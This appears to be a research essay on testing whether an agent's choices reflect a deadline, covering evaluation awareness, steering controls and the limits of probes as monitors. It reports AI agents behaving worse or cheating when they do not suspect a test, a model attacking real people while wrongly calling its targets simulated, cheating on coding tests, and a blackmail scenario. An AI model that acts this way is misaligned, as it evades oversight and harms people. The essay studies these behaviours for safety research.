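Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the success rate in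 opposite directions.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added a line stating that it was part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The share of runs with cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose the line because it had looked the most telling in earlier tests. The line also hinted at the purpose of the test, which may explain why the result differs from Hsu and Arnesen's.

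Models often suspect they are being tested without saying so in their output. Anthropic scores its audit transcripts on whether the model's internal states connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 met this criterion, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

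In the warehouse, the most troublesome alternative explanation is that the agent suspects nothing happens after the run. Let q be the agent's estimate of the probability that the warehouse carries on after the agent stops. If the agent has a timeless goal and expects to stop in 10 steps, the order is worth 30q units to it, so it should take the 10 units if q is below 1/3. If it expects 30 more steps, it should place the order whatever q is. An agent with a timeless goal that thinks nothing happens after the run therefore makes the same choices as one with a deadline.

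Models do form such beliefs, sometimes for bad reasons. During a security evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So asking a copy of the warehouse agent whether late orders arrive isn't enough, since the agent may not act on the answer. Starting each run with stock ordered in earlier runs would help, because it would give the agent evidence that the warehouse persists.

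Researchers could also run a probe for evaluation awareness alongside the time probe, but such probes easily learn to detect something else, such as the prompt's format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B with benchmark questions as tests and ordinary chat as real use. She trained another on data that included tests and real use in each format. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

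| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Ordinary chat | Chat rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and purpose linked | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Format and purpose separated | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The probe trained the usual way had learned to recognise a multiple-choice layout. The better probe may have learned partly to recognise the datasets, because its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead uses 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test.

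If u is the direction of the evaluation probe, scaled to length one, adding αv changes its reading at the steered layer by α(u·v) whatever the agent now suspects. Researchers can avoid this by removing the overlap from the time vector first:

v⊥ = v − (u·v)u

Any change in the evaluation probe's reading then has to come from later computation, which makes it worth investigating.

A simpler control is to steer the other way. If an agent has 30 steps left, steering it towards 50 creates as much conflict with the transcript as steering it towards 10. If the conflict itself makes the agent cautious, it should take the 10 units more often in both cases. Its choices should change only when steering lowers its estimate of the steps left if it is responding to a deadline instead.

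### Dates that make a task harder or impossible

Changing the date can change an agent's performance without affecting its goals. When Zahran and colleagues changed the date, some test answers flipped between right and wrong. In agent tasks, the date is also often part of the task itself. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests, an airline agent has to rebook flights and process refunds under the airline's rules. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. The faults include past dates that make the requested action impossible, according to *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves these tasks out.

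If someone moves the clock in such a benchmark past a flight's departure, an agent may score lower for following the rules and refusing to rebook it. The same could happen in the warehouse if steering the date made the agent think a supplier's offer had expired, so the task should contain no opening hours, expiry dates or seasonal prices. The one-month order that separates a calendar deadline from a year switch also helps here. If steering the date to June 2028 changes the choice about that order, the cause is the unfamiliar date or a year switch, not a deadline at the end of 2028.

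### Urgency and impatience

Text about having little time left is often also about hurry, and a probe can pick up both. There is good evidence that models have directions for something like urgency. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to write "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt".

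Emotion vectors affect a model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style Elo rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity's description raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over a rival half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. A time vector with a little emotion mixed in could therefore change how attractive the warehouse order looks to the model, especially if researchers apply it to the words that describe the order.

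Desperation may also accompany a shortage of time in ordinary work. According to one of the study's figure captions, reproduced by MarketNews, the "desperate" vector becomes active deep in a coding session as Claude notices how fast it is using its token budget. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that steering with this vector made the model cheat more on programming tests, while steering towards "calm" made it cheat less. In some of the steered runs, the text showed no emotion, so calm reasoning in the warehouse wouldn't prove that the time vector contained no urgency.

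As a control, researchers could make an urgency vector from text that says nothing about time, such as reports of a burst pipe, and steer with it. If agents take the 10 units as often as they do under the time vector, the original result is poor evidence that they were acting on a deadline. Researchers could also use the formula for v⊥ to remove the urgency direction from the time vector, then repeat the experiment.

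Changing only the order's delay wouldn't rule out impatience. Suppose steering makes the agent value a delivery 7% less for each step of delay. The 30 units are then worth about 7 if they arrive after 20 steps (30 × 0.93²⁰) and about 21 if they arrive after five. The agent refuses the slow order and places the fast one, as it would with a deadline 10 steps away.

Varying the size of the order as well as the delay would distinguish an impatient agent from one with a deadline. For each delay, researchers can find the smallest order that the agent prefers to 10 units now. For a delay of k steps, this is about 10/0.93ᵏ units if the agent is impatient and 10/Pₖ units if it has a deadline, where Pₖ is the agent's estimate of the probability that at least k steps remain. The table assumes that Pₖ is 1 for delays of up to 10 steps and 0.02 for longer ones.

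| Delay in steps | Smallest order, impatient agent | Smallest order, agent with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 10 |
| 9 | 19 | 10 |
| 11 | 22 | 500 |
| 20 | 43 | 500 |

A real agent's estimate would be less precise, so the jump would become a steep slope. The slope should still move if steering changes the estimate from 10 steps to 15. Steady impatience would not explain a slope at either point.

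### Damage from the vector itself

Even a small disturbance can change a decision if the model was undecided. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled how reasoning models would finish a partly written response. In one example, the model had a 70% chance of complying with a request after a first sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to", and a 40% chance after one beginning "Alright, so I need to". A steering vector that only makes "Alright" more likely could therefore change what an agent does.

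Steering with random vectors of the same size measures this kind of effect, but one or two vectors aren't enough. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane to control how often a model refuses requests. When one of the two directions that define the plane was random, the method worked noticeably worse in most models but still worked well in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-3B changed erratically in the tests with random directions. Li and Li used 59 random vectors per model, which is a better standard.

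Vectors of the same size can still disturb the model by different amounts, because they may change the length of the activation differently. For a vector v of length one,

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random v is nearly at right angles to h, so h·v is close to zero. If the activation h has length 100 and the steering strength is 20, a random vector increases the length to about 102, while a time vector at 60 degrees to h increases it to about 111. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the effects of direction and length by changing each independently. In the warehouse example, researchers could rescale every steered activation to its original length, for both the time vector and the random ones.

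Researchers should test whether steered agents can still make easy choices. An agent that has to choose between 10 units now and 30 units now should take the 30 under either kind of goal. If steering makes it take the 10, it may have stopped comparing quantities, or the steering vector may make the model more likely to produce the words that name the smaller option. Swapping the order of the options would help distinguish these explanations.

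### Models that notice an injected vector

Some models can report that someone has changed their activations. The basic experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a vector for a concept and tests whether the model notices an injected thought. An agent that notices something odd might become more cautious and take 10 units now, because that looks safer than waiting for an order.

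An agent could react to the time vector as an intrusion even if it never connects it with time. As its title suggests, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that a model may notice an injected vector without knowing what it represents. The paper calculates detection rates from coherent replies only, because very strong vectors often produce garbled ones. The known results on detection mostly come from strong injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) makes each vector by subtracting the average activation for unrelated words from the activation for a concept, and Gemma3-27B detected injections best when this difference was multiplied by four. A time vector that changes an estimate by 20 steps could be much smaller.

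Even if the steering stops before the agent chooses, the agent may still detect it. *Latent Introspection*, another 2026 paper, studies injections that affect only earlier text, with no steering while the model answers. According to its subtitle, models can detect these injections. Pausing the warehouse agent and recomputing its transcript with the time vector would leave similar traces.

The best comparison would use vectors for unrelated concepts that agents notice as often as the time vector. Researchers could ask separate copies whether anything seems unusual with the time vector, with the unrelated vectors and with no steering. They could then adjust the strengths until the detection rates for the two kinds of vector match. If only the time vector changes the choice about the order, detection alone can't explain the result. However, an agent may react to an injection it doesn't report,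 and this control would miss that.

### Agents that correct themselves from the transcript

The transcript still shows the true number of steps, and the agent can reread it at any time. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards irrelevant subjects while the models answered practical questions. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability and steered towards body positions, it began to write about standing and sitting, then said it had made a mistake and returned to probability, even though the steering continued. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and none of 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart.

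The model doesn't need to detect the steering vector to correct itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening that a steered model had written, the copy corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering in a matched test. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Steering seems to make mistakes harder to spot and fix.

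These figures count only explicit restarts after obvious changes of subject. An agent might correct its step count silently. It might also correct itself more often than Llama did, because a line such as "step 4 of 34" conflicts with the vector at every step. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, so an agent whose prompt tells it to keep checking its progress may be especially hard to steer.

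Self-correction usually weakens a vector's effect, so it mainly makes null results harder to interpret. It can also change behaviour, if an agent that notices the contradiction asks for help or distrusts the warehouse's records. Comparing runs with and without a visible step counter would show how much the counter matters. Researchers could also copy what a steered agent wrote just before its choice into an unsteered run. If the unsteered agent makes the same choice, the text alone is enough to produce the effect, but if it goes back to placing the order, the choice depended on continued steering.

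### What a time probe says about a goal

Unlike steering, reading the probe during a run doesn't disturb the model, but the readings may not predict its behaviour. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a workshop paper by Fomin, David and LeVi, tested whether readings of this kind can warn of harmful behaviour before it happens. All three of its methods failed, for different reasons.

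In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original, with an AUROC of 1.000. But when the same direction was used as a warning signal, the reading stayed below the threshold in all 143 contexts audited just before the model's turn, and in all 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response that someone else had begun.

Probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of such unsafe openings identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of the six combinations.

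Researchers used emotion vectors on Gemma-3-27B in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of emotion, but in two versions of the scenario with the same opening, they were indistinguishable until the texts diverged. This is unavoidable because the model's activations depend only on earlier text, and it means the readings gave no warning beyond what the text had already revealed. Steering with the emotion vectors also looked less specific once the researchers compared it with steering with vectors for cats, weather, sports and geography.

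Each failure has a counterpart in the search for a deadline:

- A direction that separates a model trained with a 30-step limit from one trained without it may identify the training and say nothing about the next choice.
- A probe that predicts when warehouse agents will take the 10 units may recognise features of the warehouse. It should also work in a different task, such as managing a budget, before anyone treats it as a reading of the goal.
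- Random vectors are too weak a control on their own. A vector for weather or geography points in a direction the model already uses, so it is more likely to affect behaviour for reasons unrelated to time.

A good time probe should give the same reading for two agents with 10 steps left, even if one has a bounded goal and the other a timeless one. The probe measures the situation an agent is in, and we can infer the agent's goal only from how its choices depend on that situation.

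Other studies report more encouraging results for predicting behaviour. Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes on activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning, with labels from ten completions at each point. Across four models and six kinds of behaviour, including a preference for immediate rewards, the probes identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on final answers did worse, so activations that reveal what a model has already done differ from those that predict what it will do. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* finds that readings taken throughout the reasoning predict behaviour better than a single reading. However, Kortukov and colleagues trained and tested each probe on prompts from the same dataset, and Fomin and colleagues' probes for Llama failed when the subject changed.

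### Which explanations would remain

Damaged reasoning, surprise at conflicting dates and a general reaction to tampering are unlikely explanations if steering changes the choice in only one direction and unrelated vectors that are detected equally often have no effect. A sharp jump in the smallest order the model accepts would rule out steady impatience if the jump moves with the perceived end.

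Urgency is harder to exclude completely, because a deadline could change behaviour by creating urgency. An agent with a bounded goal might represent the approaching end partly as urgency, so removing the urgency direction from the time vector could also remove some of the real effect. Researchers could report the results with and without that direction, but if the effect disappeared without it, they still couldn't tell whether steering had changed the model's sense of remaining time or only added urgency.

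None of the steering controls can rule out that the agent believes the warehouse ends with the run. This belief produces the same jump as a deadline, in the same place, and the jump moves in the same way. Stock from earlier runs can make the belief less plausible, but we still can't tell from it what the agent believes when it chooses. We also can't tell from the choices whether the agent has a goal with a deadline or a learned habit of refusing orders that arrive after the perceived end. The goal and the habit would lead to different choices only when following the habit works against the goal, for instance if the agent learned that accepting one late order would win it 100 extra units before the run ended.
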